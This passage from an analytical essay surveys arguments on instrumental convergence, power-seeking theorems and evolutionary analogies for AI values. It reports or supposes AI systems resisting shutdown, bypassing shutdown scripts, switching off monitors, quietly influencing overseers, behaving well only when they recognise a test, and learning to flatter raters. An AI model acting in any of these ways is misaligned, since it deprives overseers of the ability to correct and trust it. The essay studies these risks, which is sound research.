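Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people do it to avoid trouble for their other plans. His example also shows how much a convergent goal can depend on circumstances, since people in a country without income tax would not have this goal.

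*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that an AI would seek resources because most goals need some, and having more usually makes better outcomes possible. Bostrom argues that this holds even for a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. If it could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch would be enough for the whole expansion. Without technology that makes expansion this easy, an agent may sensibly decide that it has enough resources.

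Omohundro adds that an agent will want to protect the way it measures success. A chess robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its designers made that number its goal, it could increase the number and never play again, but a false count would be useless to a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

Whether a rational agent must keep its goals is more disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it need not. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to any of its goals. In online discussion of the paper, one reply is that AI systems will plausibly judge the whole future by what they value now. To such an agent, a future in which it keeps its goal would usually look better than one in which it doesn't.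 That seems right, but it assumes something about the agent's preferences beyond instrumental rationality. People don't always have such preferences. Bostrom mentions that someone may decide to have a child while expecting to love the child later in a way they can't yet feel.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent has reason to pursue. Being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather have the time. Similarly, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. People have told him that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want,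 so this claim assumes something about the AI's desires, when the argument was supposed to hold whatever the AI wants. He has a point, although greater ability does reduce the time a project takes and the risk of failure, and agents with many different goals would care about both.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because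 he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Arguments that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and evidence that power is useful does not establish it.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that even the weakest claim is unclear until someone explains what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts are adequate. Modellers can avoid part of this problem by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and asking which action scores highest, as they mostly do in the mathematical work on convergence.

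### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind, which a small example can illustrate. An agent can let itself be switched off permanently, or it can carry on and choose one of three other final states: playing chess, proving theorems or tending a garden. It cares only about which of the four states it ends up in. We don't know its goal, so we give each state a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties.

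Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward. One of them is being off, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on, so staying on is the best action with probability 3/4. If there were 99 other states instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, the average value of the best future an agent can reach from where it is. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the reward for being off averages 1/2, while the best of the three other rewards averages 3/4, so the agent has more power if it stays on.

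The theorem doesn't require the rewards to come from any particular distribution. Take four different numbers, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, and assign them to the four states in every possible order. There are 24 orders. Being off gets the 9 in six of them, so carrying on is best in the other 18. The same is true of any four different numbers, and this is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour carrying on. The general theorem covers agents that move through many states and give less weight to later rewards. As Thorstad explains, it compares the possible futures that follow two actions. If we can relabel the states so that every future available after the second action is also available after the first, then the first action is best under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards as the second. (The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach either region by some other action.)

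Being off usually loses such comparisons because it is a single state that leads nowhere else. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they give little argument for this. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxes the assumption that the agent always finds the best action and covers many other decision-makers, provided that changing their objective would redirect what they do. Clark defends a version of instrumental convergence, but notes that this result too describes tendencies across many possible objectives, not any one agent.

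### How training changes the result

Developers don't choose an AI's rewards at random, and training can make some states more attractive and can affect which differences between states matter to the agent. The next table shows results for the four-state example under several assumptions. In each case, the rewards start out spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What training does | Chance that carrying on is best |
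|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Adds 0.25 to the reward for being off | 50% |
| Adds 0.5 to the reward for being off | 27% |
| Adds 0.5 to the reward for proving theorems | 91% |
| Makes the agent indifferent between the three other states, so that they share one random reward | 50% |

A developer who rewards an agent for accepting shutdown may therefore reverse the result, and one who rewards it only for proving theorems may strengthen it. The size of the effect also matters. With a bonus of 0.5 for being off, the chance that carrying on is best never rises above 50%, however many other states there are, because half the time being off is worth more than 1, the most any other state can be worth. If rewards had no upper limit, enough alternatives would outweigh any fixed bonus.

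Thorstad makes a related objection. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would hate helping her and mildly enjoy robbing her. It does not follow that he is lucky not to have those values, or that he would easily have acquired them with different parents. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of criminal value systems without making it much more likely that he had one of them. As with the earlier counting arguments, how likely an AI is to have particular values depends on which values training tends to produce.

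He also imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland offered seven final states and the rest of the world offered three, the reasoning above would give a 70% chance that entering Dreamland was best. If that is right, developers have an easy way to keep AI systems harmless. But a sophisticated agent might see that all the dreams were much the same, in which case counting states was a mistake in the original example too. Defenders can reply that an agent with goals in the outside world would care about many differences there and none between dreams. That is plausible, but it means counting only the differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to apply without knowing what those are.

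### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom that an AI's desires might be random and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, that assigns a random utility to each possible course of the world. The utilities are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. In a single decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse, whatever A and B are. This includes choices between surviving and dying, or between getting rich and staying poor.

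With three or more options, some become likelier than others. Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain result and each of two others is a coin toss between two results, with all five results different. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random desires, so it is extremely high or low less often than the value of the certain result. The certain action is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If the desires follow a bell curve, the certain action is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. Gallow sees no reason why gaining resources or intelligence should generally leave less to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may find it harder to foresee what it will choose afterwards.

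She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her with only one. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. This supports including goal preservation on Bostrom's list, at least in simple cases.

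Finally, Sia is biased towards actions that allow more choices later. If she is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably not take the first, because it is unlikely to be better than all those still to come. The same reasoning gave 3/4 in the example with four states.

Gallow nevertheless finds no general bias towards survival. He imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her available plans begin with playing, so if her desires are random and she sticks to whichever plan is best, she will probably play. In the earlier example, the mathematics favoured carrying on because we had placed three choices after it and none after being switched off. If we had placed those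 choices after the dangerous option, the same mathematics would have favoured that option.

Real agents rarely face Gallow's version of roulette, and an agent must survive to make choices, so survival and having more choices will usually go together. Defenders can also object to comparing complete plans in pairs. Even if every plan is equally likely to beat every other, the best plan will probably begin with "improve your technology" if most plans do. In his replies to commenters, Gallow accepts that there are more such plans but adds that they may leave more to chance, which counts against them. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in the decision under discussion. He also asks critics of his probability distribution over desires to say which one they would use instead.

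Clark avoids that question by starting from the goal. If achieving a goal requires an agent to keep working for a year, then stopping the agent after a month makes success less likely. This is true whatever the goal is, and the argument doesn't assume anything about how common such goals are. It does assume that the agent is sure of its goal and its competence, since otherwise an interruption might correct a mistake, as in the off-switch game. It also assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to the agents Thornley proposes to train. Clark concedes to Gallow that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The agent may have stronger reasons to do something else, or no practical way to prevent the interruption.

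### When agents can rank options by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is partly a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney too imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function, but he assumes less about how it is generated. His approach favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of utilities, and makes it almost certain that the agent cares about something. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

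If one situation allows everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. With some idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

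Most real choices don't fit, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that we can't rank all situations by how much power they confer in a way that would predict a random agent's choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence. The power to block lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The power to boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

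| The agent's utilities | Average utility with the power to block | Average utility with the power to boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for one | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes all but one outcome wants to be able to prevent the bad one, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants to make it more likely. No single ranking of these two kinds of influence would predict what both agents choose. To predict an agent's choice, we need to know something about the pattern of its utilities, but not which outcomes it likes.

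This problem matters less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. An expected-utility maximiser that could bring about any outcome with certainty could bring about its favourite, so it would not prefer a different situation. Almost complete control is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good or the drawbacks of seizing control are too great. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence when there are many rivals of similar strength and none can hope for that much control.

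Tarsney is careful about how much this shows. Power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. An agent might also dislike seeking power, although someone who knew nothing about its preferences would have to think it equally likely to enjoy it. Nor does Tarsney claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair answer to critics who stress that the biases are small, provided that the agent could succeed and the power it sought would be harmful.

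### From seeking power to disempowering humanity

One argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, which will probably seek power at our expense. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity to make them drink more. The argument works only if the systems give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighs everything people would lose.

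Some AI systems have learned the wrong thing. A simple agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting full of keys, kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such examples fall far short of the misalignment the argument requires, and that many depend on very simple systems. Language models understand much more than these systems do. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

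That conversation is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, since a system can explain why an action is wrong and still take it. But Thorstad's bank example applies, because an agent that finds power useful may care about other things more.

Clark describes a possibility between bank robbery and perfect obedience. An AI that valued human welfare would have no reason to wipe people out, but it might still want to reduce the chance of anyone overriding its decisions. It could become indispensable or influence the few people with the authority to stop it, perhaps without making anyone's life noticeably worse. People would keep their formal right to intervene but never use it. To preserve human control, an agent that cares about human welfare would also need to value that control or believe that people might correct its mistakes.

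### How far ahead, how much and with what chance?

Much of the disagreement depends on assumptions that the short version of the argument leaves out, such as that the agent cares about the distant future. Suppose an agent can produce one unit of something it values every day, or spend ten days acquiring resources and then produce two units a day forever. If it values each day's output at 95% of the previous day's, acquiring the resources is about 20% better. At 90%, it is about 30% worse. So an agent with the first discount rate would acquire the resources and an agent with the second would not, even though both value the same thing and would produce more of it in the long run by acquiring them.

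Bostrom also assumes in places that the agent's goal has no natural limit. He argues that even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources forever, because it could always check its count once more. He adds that this holds only if checking has no drawback that matters to the agent. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent dislikes each check as much as it would dislike losing 0.01 points, it will stop after two. In this case, a limited goal and a small dislike of wasting effort, or of disturbing people, are therefore enough to stop the expansion.

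The agent also needs a realistic chance of success. Suppose it values its prospects under human control at 60, success in seizing power at 100 and failure at 0. Trying is worthwhile only if it would succeed more than 60% of the time. Bostrom's strongest claims about self-improvement and resources concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would easily meet this condition. Current systems would not meet it if their aim were world domination. But instrumental goals can be much smaller. An agent that expects a monitor to interfere with its task needs only to switch the monitor off, and the October 2026 incidents at OpenAI show that this can be easy.

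## How far does human evolution predict the values that training produces?

Instrumental reasoning helps to predict how an agent will pursue its goals, but not what those goals are. To predict the goals, many writers start from natural selection, the only process known to have produced a generally intelligent mind. It selected our ancestors for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes, either by having offspring or by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Yet hardly anyone tries to maximise this. People use contraception, adopt unrelated children and eat ice cream when they are already full. If selection for one thing produced creatures that value many others, training an AI for one thing may also produce a system that values others.

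According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training a system for X gives it a set of drives, A to E, that together produce X in training. If circumstances change and A no longer leads to X, the system still wants A. People's taste for sugar and fat, for example, used to lead them to nourishing food and now leads them to ice cream. Developers also have a problem that evolution did not, because X is usually only their best attempt to measure what they want.

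### Could anyone have predicted human values?

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch apes on the savannah and try to predict how they will develop. An alien who knew only that selection favours reproduction might expect the apes' descendants to be eager to donate to sperm banks. One who studied how the apes lived would probably predict better. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist called Simplicia argues that aliens could have foreseen that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than how common their genes were. Her opponent, Doomimir, agrees that sensible aliens could have foreseen this, but adds that they would expect today's language models to care about three things for which humans have no words.

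Yudkowsky and Soares think the aliens' task was much harder than this, because people's values also depend on which arguments they hear and which ideas spread. The Christian belief that all souls are equal before God helped end slavery in most of the world. It may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to send missionaries to distant peoples. To predict modern attitudes to slavery, the aliens would have had to foresee all of this from watching apes.

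Both sides can be right, since a liking for sugar is easier to predict than a belief in universal rights. But safety often depends on the harder kind of prediction. A developer may predict that a model will persist with programming problems and still not know whether it will stop when someone asks it to.

### The two processes compared

Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection with gradient descent in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the parody of the counting argument described earlier, adds human learning to the comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*.

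| | Natural selection | Learning in a human lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A genome of about 750 megabytes | The connections in a brain | Every parameter in the network |
| How fast | A few bits per generation | Perhaps two updates a second | An adjustment to every parameter after each batch of text |
| Environment | For early humans, bands of hunter-gatherers | A family and a culture | Human text and artificial tasks |
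| Who chooses the experiences | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner, in part | Developers |
| What lasts | Genes | Whatever the learner passes on to others | The weights, which developers can copy exactly |

The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. Gradient descent can adjust each parameter directly, whereas natural selection can shape the connections in a brain only through genes that influence how the whole brain grows.

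Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this limit helps explain why people are kind and honest. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A complete guide to faking friendship would not fit into a handful of genes, but genes that make people actually care about their friends produce much the same behaviour. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when they could safely lie. A large network has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to adopt the simple solution of being a friend. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore would not expect gradient descent to produce human values even in a perfect copy of our ancestors' environment. They doubt that even natural selection would produce those values again if it started over from something like a jellyfish.

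The argument is plausible as an account of human honesty, but a network with room for a long list of patterns won't necessarily learn such a list. The network that learned to add had room for a huge number of wrong answers and still found the general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions, so the disagreement is about how strong that preference is. The argument would also apply to bad motives. If training can produce friendly conversation without friendship, it can presumably produce competitive behaviour without a general desire to dominate.

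Natural selection also has the advantage that it can change how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts numbers within a design that engineers have fixed in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think this sometimes lets evolution find deeper and more powerful tricks.

### Where empathy may have come from

Many people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their own toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction grew out of the ability to predict other people. Early humans lived in groups where it was useful to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but these humans had similar brains, so they could imagine having another person's knowledge and wishes and see what they themselves would then think or do. The machinery for this was never completely separate from their own feelings, so imagining someone's pain hurt a little.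 Evolution may later have reused the same machinery to give people an idea of themselves.

An AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it could use to predict people by imagining itself in their place. It has no toes or pain nerves, so it can't work out what a stubbed toe feels like by imagining its own, and it can't predict what people will find funny by asking what it finds funny. It has to learn a model of something unlike itself, and it may be able to do so without sharing any of the feelings it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood.

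They admit that the true history is probably messier. They do not draw this implication, but if the guess is right, we should expect any spontaneous empathy in AI systems to extend first to one another, because an AI can use itself as a template for predicting other copies of itself. The story also assumes that an AI is unlike us when it begins to model us. The next section discusses whether a network becomes more like us by predicting our writing.

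### Did evolution fail for reasons of its own?

Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that we can learn very little about AI from human evolution, because evolution never acted on human values directly. It shaped how brains learn and the circuits that make some experiences rewarding, such as eating when hungry. Each person then acquires values over a lifetime. Pope therefore thinks the closest human counterpart to training an AI is a child growing up, because in both cases learning acts directly on the mind that ends up with the values.

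We also have much more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Billions of people have grown up with different genes and in different surroundings, and psychologists can study them now, but humanity evolved only once, long ago. Pope roughly estimated that 60% of our expectations about AI values should come from human learning, 4% from evolution, and the rest from other sources such as economics and experiments with AI. He later shifted much of the weight towards the experiments.

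Human learning gives a more encouraging picture. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that great power would change that. He isn't claiming that people value whatever their brains reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a beloved relative, because they care about the relative and not only about the reward.

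Pope also argues that evolution could not have made us value genetic fitness, however strong the selection pressure. Our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could care about it more than others did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Evolution's failure to instil this value therefore doesn't show how hard it is to instil one that the learner can understand.

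In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two models trained on different data than like one model moved to a new setting, because every modern person learned their values in the modern world. This contradicts the usual account, in which evolution trained people in one environment and they misbehaved in another.

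The essay mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. Those who predict it often point to the sudden rise of human civilisation. Pope attributes that rise to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, he says, death destroys the results. If human culture saved even one part in 10,000, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers can't make a similar gain, because they don't let a system learn for a billion steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the next. Pope compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose explosions are no evidence about other companies' cars.

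Parts of this comparison are less certain than they appear. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, for instance when the young imitate their parents, and nobody knows exactly which change set off human culture. Training has also moved slightly towards the two-level arrangement that Pope describes, because models now reason a great deal between weight updates.

### Was fitness ever the target?

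The analogy also assumes that evolution aimed at fitness the way developers aim at a high score. Fitness is better understood as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait can change. When soot blackened parts of industrial England, dark peppered moths became harder for birds to see than light ones. If light moths each have three surviving offspring out of 300 and dark moths have four, a population that starts out evenly split will be nearly nine-tenths dark after seven generations. When the air became cleaner, light moths had the advantage again.

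Simplicia makes a similar point in *The Standard Analogy*. We naturally say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, although we could also say that she breeds them for fitness, since the cows she selects leave more calves. In the same way, we can say that nature selected our ancestors for mating, hunting, gathering, finding allies and avoiding disease, and people still want to do most of these things. Contraception is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because people limited the size of their families long before modern methods existed, and many still want children and look after them devotedly.

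On this description, humans turned out much closer to what evolution selected for. Similarly, a model would come to value something like the concrete behaviour that earned high scores, which may not be what its developers meant to encourage. If people scoring its answers prefer flattery to correction, the model may learn to flatter them. A developer who wants to predict a model's values should therefore look at what the scoring rewards in practice.

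### How surprising was the human outcome?

Mowshowitz defends the analogy in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that everyone would have taken this as a reassuring sign about AI, so the opposite outcome must be at least slightly worrying.

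Pope answers on the same page that an outcome is evidence for a theory only if the theory makes it more likely. Suppose we start by assuming a 50% chance that powerful learning processes generally produce unintended goals. If the human outcome was certain given that tendency and had a 10% chance without it, seeing the outcome should raise our estimate to 91%. If it had an 80% chance without the tendency, our estimate should rise only to 56%. Pope thinks evolution's peculiar arrangement made the outcome almost certain either way, in which case the estimate should hardly move. He argues that even if AI agents simply do what they were trained to do, and the same is true of humans, we should expect ancient and modern humans to behave very differently, because they learned from different experiences.

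The two men therefore disagree mainly about how surprising the human outcome was. Pope's explanation makes it less surprising, but a figure near 100% would require great confidence about a history that nobody has fully explained. It seems reasonable to treat evolution as weak evidence of a general tendency, easily outweighed by direct experiments on AI.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Pope's explanation is reassuring. If people's values depend on the conditions in which they learn, an AI's values presumably do too, and developers keep changing those conditions and building more capable systems. This is a fair point, but Pope would reply that we should then study how those conditions affect AI itself.

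### Selective breeding

Training also resembles selective breeding, in which people choose which traits to favour. Breeders have produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Simplicia, in *The Standard Analogy*, expects dogs bred for both friendliness and intelligence to remain fairly friendly even as they became cleverer than us.

Doomimir replies with two cases in which selective breeding failed. Experimenters selected insects for small populations, hoping they would restrain their breeding, but got insects that ate larvae. Breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia answers that a breeder who had thought carefully about what she was selecting for could have avoided such results. The breeders had measured each hen's own output, and the hens did very well on that measure.

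Training gives developers much finer control than breeding does. A breeder can work only with existing variation, and nobody expects to breed an animal that speaks perfect English. Simplicia argues that evolution gave our ancestors very sparse guidance. The only signal was which genes became more common, so the easiest drives that happened to work were good enough. Pre-training, in contrast, gives a language model billions of examples of exactly what should come next, which leaves far less room for strange solutions.

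Her argument is strongest for pre-training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can be much more like breeding, since an agent may take hundreds of actions and receive a single score for the finished program. The score does not show which of its habits were good. Doomimir also points out that dense examples constrain only what a model does in situations like those examples. He compares hoping to get human values this way to training a simple text generator on Shakespeare's surviving plays in order to recover the lost ones. Simplicia wonders whether it would matter much if the result were only a good approximation.

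### Reward and the goals it produces

The AI researcher Alex Turner, whom Pope quotes in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, explains why a system trained with reward need not want reward. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Children learn early to recognise lollipops and people, so they can easily come to value them. But reward cannot strengthen a desire for genetic fitness in someone who never thinks about it. Similarly, an AI's reward is a number that the training procedure uses to determine which calculations become more likely. The network may never represent that number, just as a dog can learn to sit without knowing its owner's training plan.

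Simplicia contrasts this with an older way of imagining reward, in which someone searches all possible programs for the one that gets people to press a reward button most often. That search might well find a program that tricks people or seizes the button. Actual reinforcement learning strengthens behavior the system has already shown, and developers often add a penalty for answers that the original text predictor would almost never have given. A little reinforcement may therefore steer the system without making it seek out the button.

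But Turner's argument also suggests how reward could become a goal. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward and training. If a model often reasons about how developers will score its answers, and scores better as a result, training may strengthen that reasoning. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training shows that models can have such thoughts. Reward is therefore one of the goals that training could produce in these models, though it does not automatically become the goal.

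Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Early examples are an agent that went right instead of collecting a coin and one that collected keys and ignored chests. These agents resemble people who eat too much ice cream, except that the experimenters knew exactly what the training had rewarded and could change it to see the effect.

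Later cases involve much more capable systems and are harder to interpret. In his review, Mowshowitz recalls a hacking exercise in which the target server had not started, and OpenAI's o1 found a way to start it so that it output the secret data directly. He takes this to suggest that training a model to succeed at many tasks produces a general tendency to find some way to finish them. Palisade gave a similar explanation for why some models bypassed a shutdown script. But o1 was doing what the exercise asked, though in an unexpected way, and nobody varied its training to see where the tendency came from. The coin experiment is better evidence about how goals form, even though its agent was far simpler.

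### Do values require something to lose?

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, cited earlier for an objection to the orthogonality thesis, traces values back to self-maintenance. A living thing must constantly rebuild its own parts or die, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Animals have evolved quick tests that stand in for natural selection itself. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. More complicated creatures have many such tests, including pain, fear and curiosity, and the tests often conflict.

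A language model has no such process to maintain. It produces text for other people, and data centre staff supply its electricity. Heylighen concludes that its preferences are acquired and that its goals come from its users. He also argues that the urge to dominate evolved in creatures that competed for food and mates, while people select AI systems for being useful. He therefore expects AI systems to flatter their users too much rather than try to rule them.

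This is a good reason not to assume that an AI has a survival instinct. But it doesn't answer the argument about instrumental goals, because Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off without such an instinct. Agents with access to tools can act to prevent their own shutdown, and some did in Palisade's experiments, although Heylighen writes that an AI would do nothing to restore its power supply.

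Heylighen also argues against instrumental convergence on the grounds that the necessary calculations are impossible. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and the real world has far more. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. Each solution could also create new problems, such as rust on metal parts chosen to resist termites. An intelligent system has to ignore almost everything. He thinks it needs a broad set of values to judge what is relevant, which an AI devoted to one rigid goal would lack.

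Heylighen is right that no agent can examine every possibility, but an agent doesn't have to. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining every sequence of moves, and its scoring rule contained nothing like human ethics. An agent can also remove the obstacle in front of it without a list of all possible obstacles. Heylighen describes how an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train models not to do such things, and he may be right, but in giving the example he concedes that a harmless request can lead to a harmful instrumental goal.

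### Could competition breed selfish AI?

Competition might later produce a drive to survive in AI systems, even if nothing in present training favours one. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, later versions inherit features from earlier ones, and some succeed better than others. Companies and armed forces will adopt whatever works best. An agent that will break the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may often outperform the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks expects such pressures, over many generations, to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

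In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with Simon Friederich. They accept that the three conditions hold but point out that they also hold for dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have mostly selected for friendliness, so dogs that attack people usually don't have puppies. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness because nobody is choosing, but humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release, a process Boudry calls domestication.

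Companies can compete fiercely without making aggressive products. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, since passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry adds that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that attack their makers. But he agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could develop a desire to dominate if they were left to fight for survival and reproduction without human control.

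The reply holds only while people can see what they are selecting. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders can act "only on external and visible characters". Developers mostly select AI systems by their behaviour in tests, so a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test has an advantage over one that behaves equally badly everywhere. Domestication has limits even when breeders can see well. After thousands of years, Boudry notes, cattle and pigs still struggle when people try to slaughter them. (An AI may not have an old survival instinct to remove in the first place, so the comparison could be too pessimistic here.)

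People can also lose control of which goals spread, even if no AI reproduces itself. The goal of attacking Hugging Face spread among agents although no developer had selected it. A single incident does not amount to evolution, but if agents increasingly pass instructions and memories to one another, the goals that spread best could become common whether or not they are useful to anyone.

### Building in human social drives

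Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains produce motives, treats human evolution as a source of designs for AI. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concerns a hypothetical AI that, unlike today's language models, learns much as a human brain does. Its programmers would write a reward function to serve as its equivalent of our innate drives. Byrnes expects such an AI to be ruthless by default, so he asks which human drives might make it kind.

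Byrnes proposes two drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about oneself. It leads people to want others to like and admire them, and to take pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the reversed versions of both drives that humans have for enemies, which make them enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights.

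An AI motivated by sympathy alone might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because it would only want people to feel good. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AI respect people's wishes and follow social norms. But he worries about whom the AI would treat as a friend. People seem to have innate ways of recognising one another by faces, voices and movement. An AI without these might treat humans as people treat bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

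Byrnes is also unsure whether an AI's desire for approval would survive if it became far more powerful than people. When he feels tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a far more capable AI might know that nobody could catch it. If it cared about being admired, it could also brainwash people into admiring it. But people care what Jesus or even a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Such pride doesn't seem to depend on the risk of being found out. Byrnes doesn't know whether it would last without occasional contact with people who can actually disapprove.

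Yudkowsky and Soares expect that raising AI agents in an artificial tribe would fail to reproduce human values. Byrnes proposes that programmers build human drives into an AI directly, rather than simulate a tribe to produce them. But he accepts that the same drives might lead to different behaviour in an AI, because people develop their values while growing up in human bodies, in a human culture and at human speed.

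## Does training on human text justify expecting human-like values?

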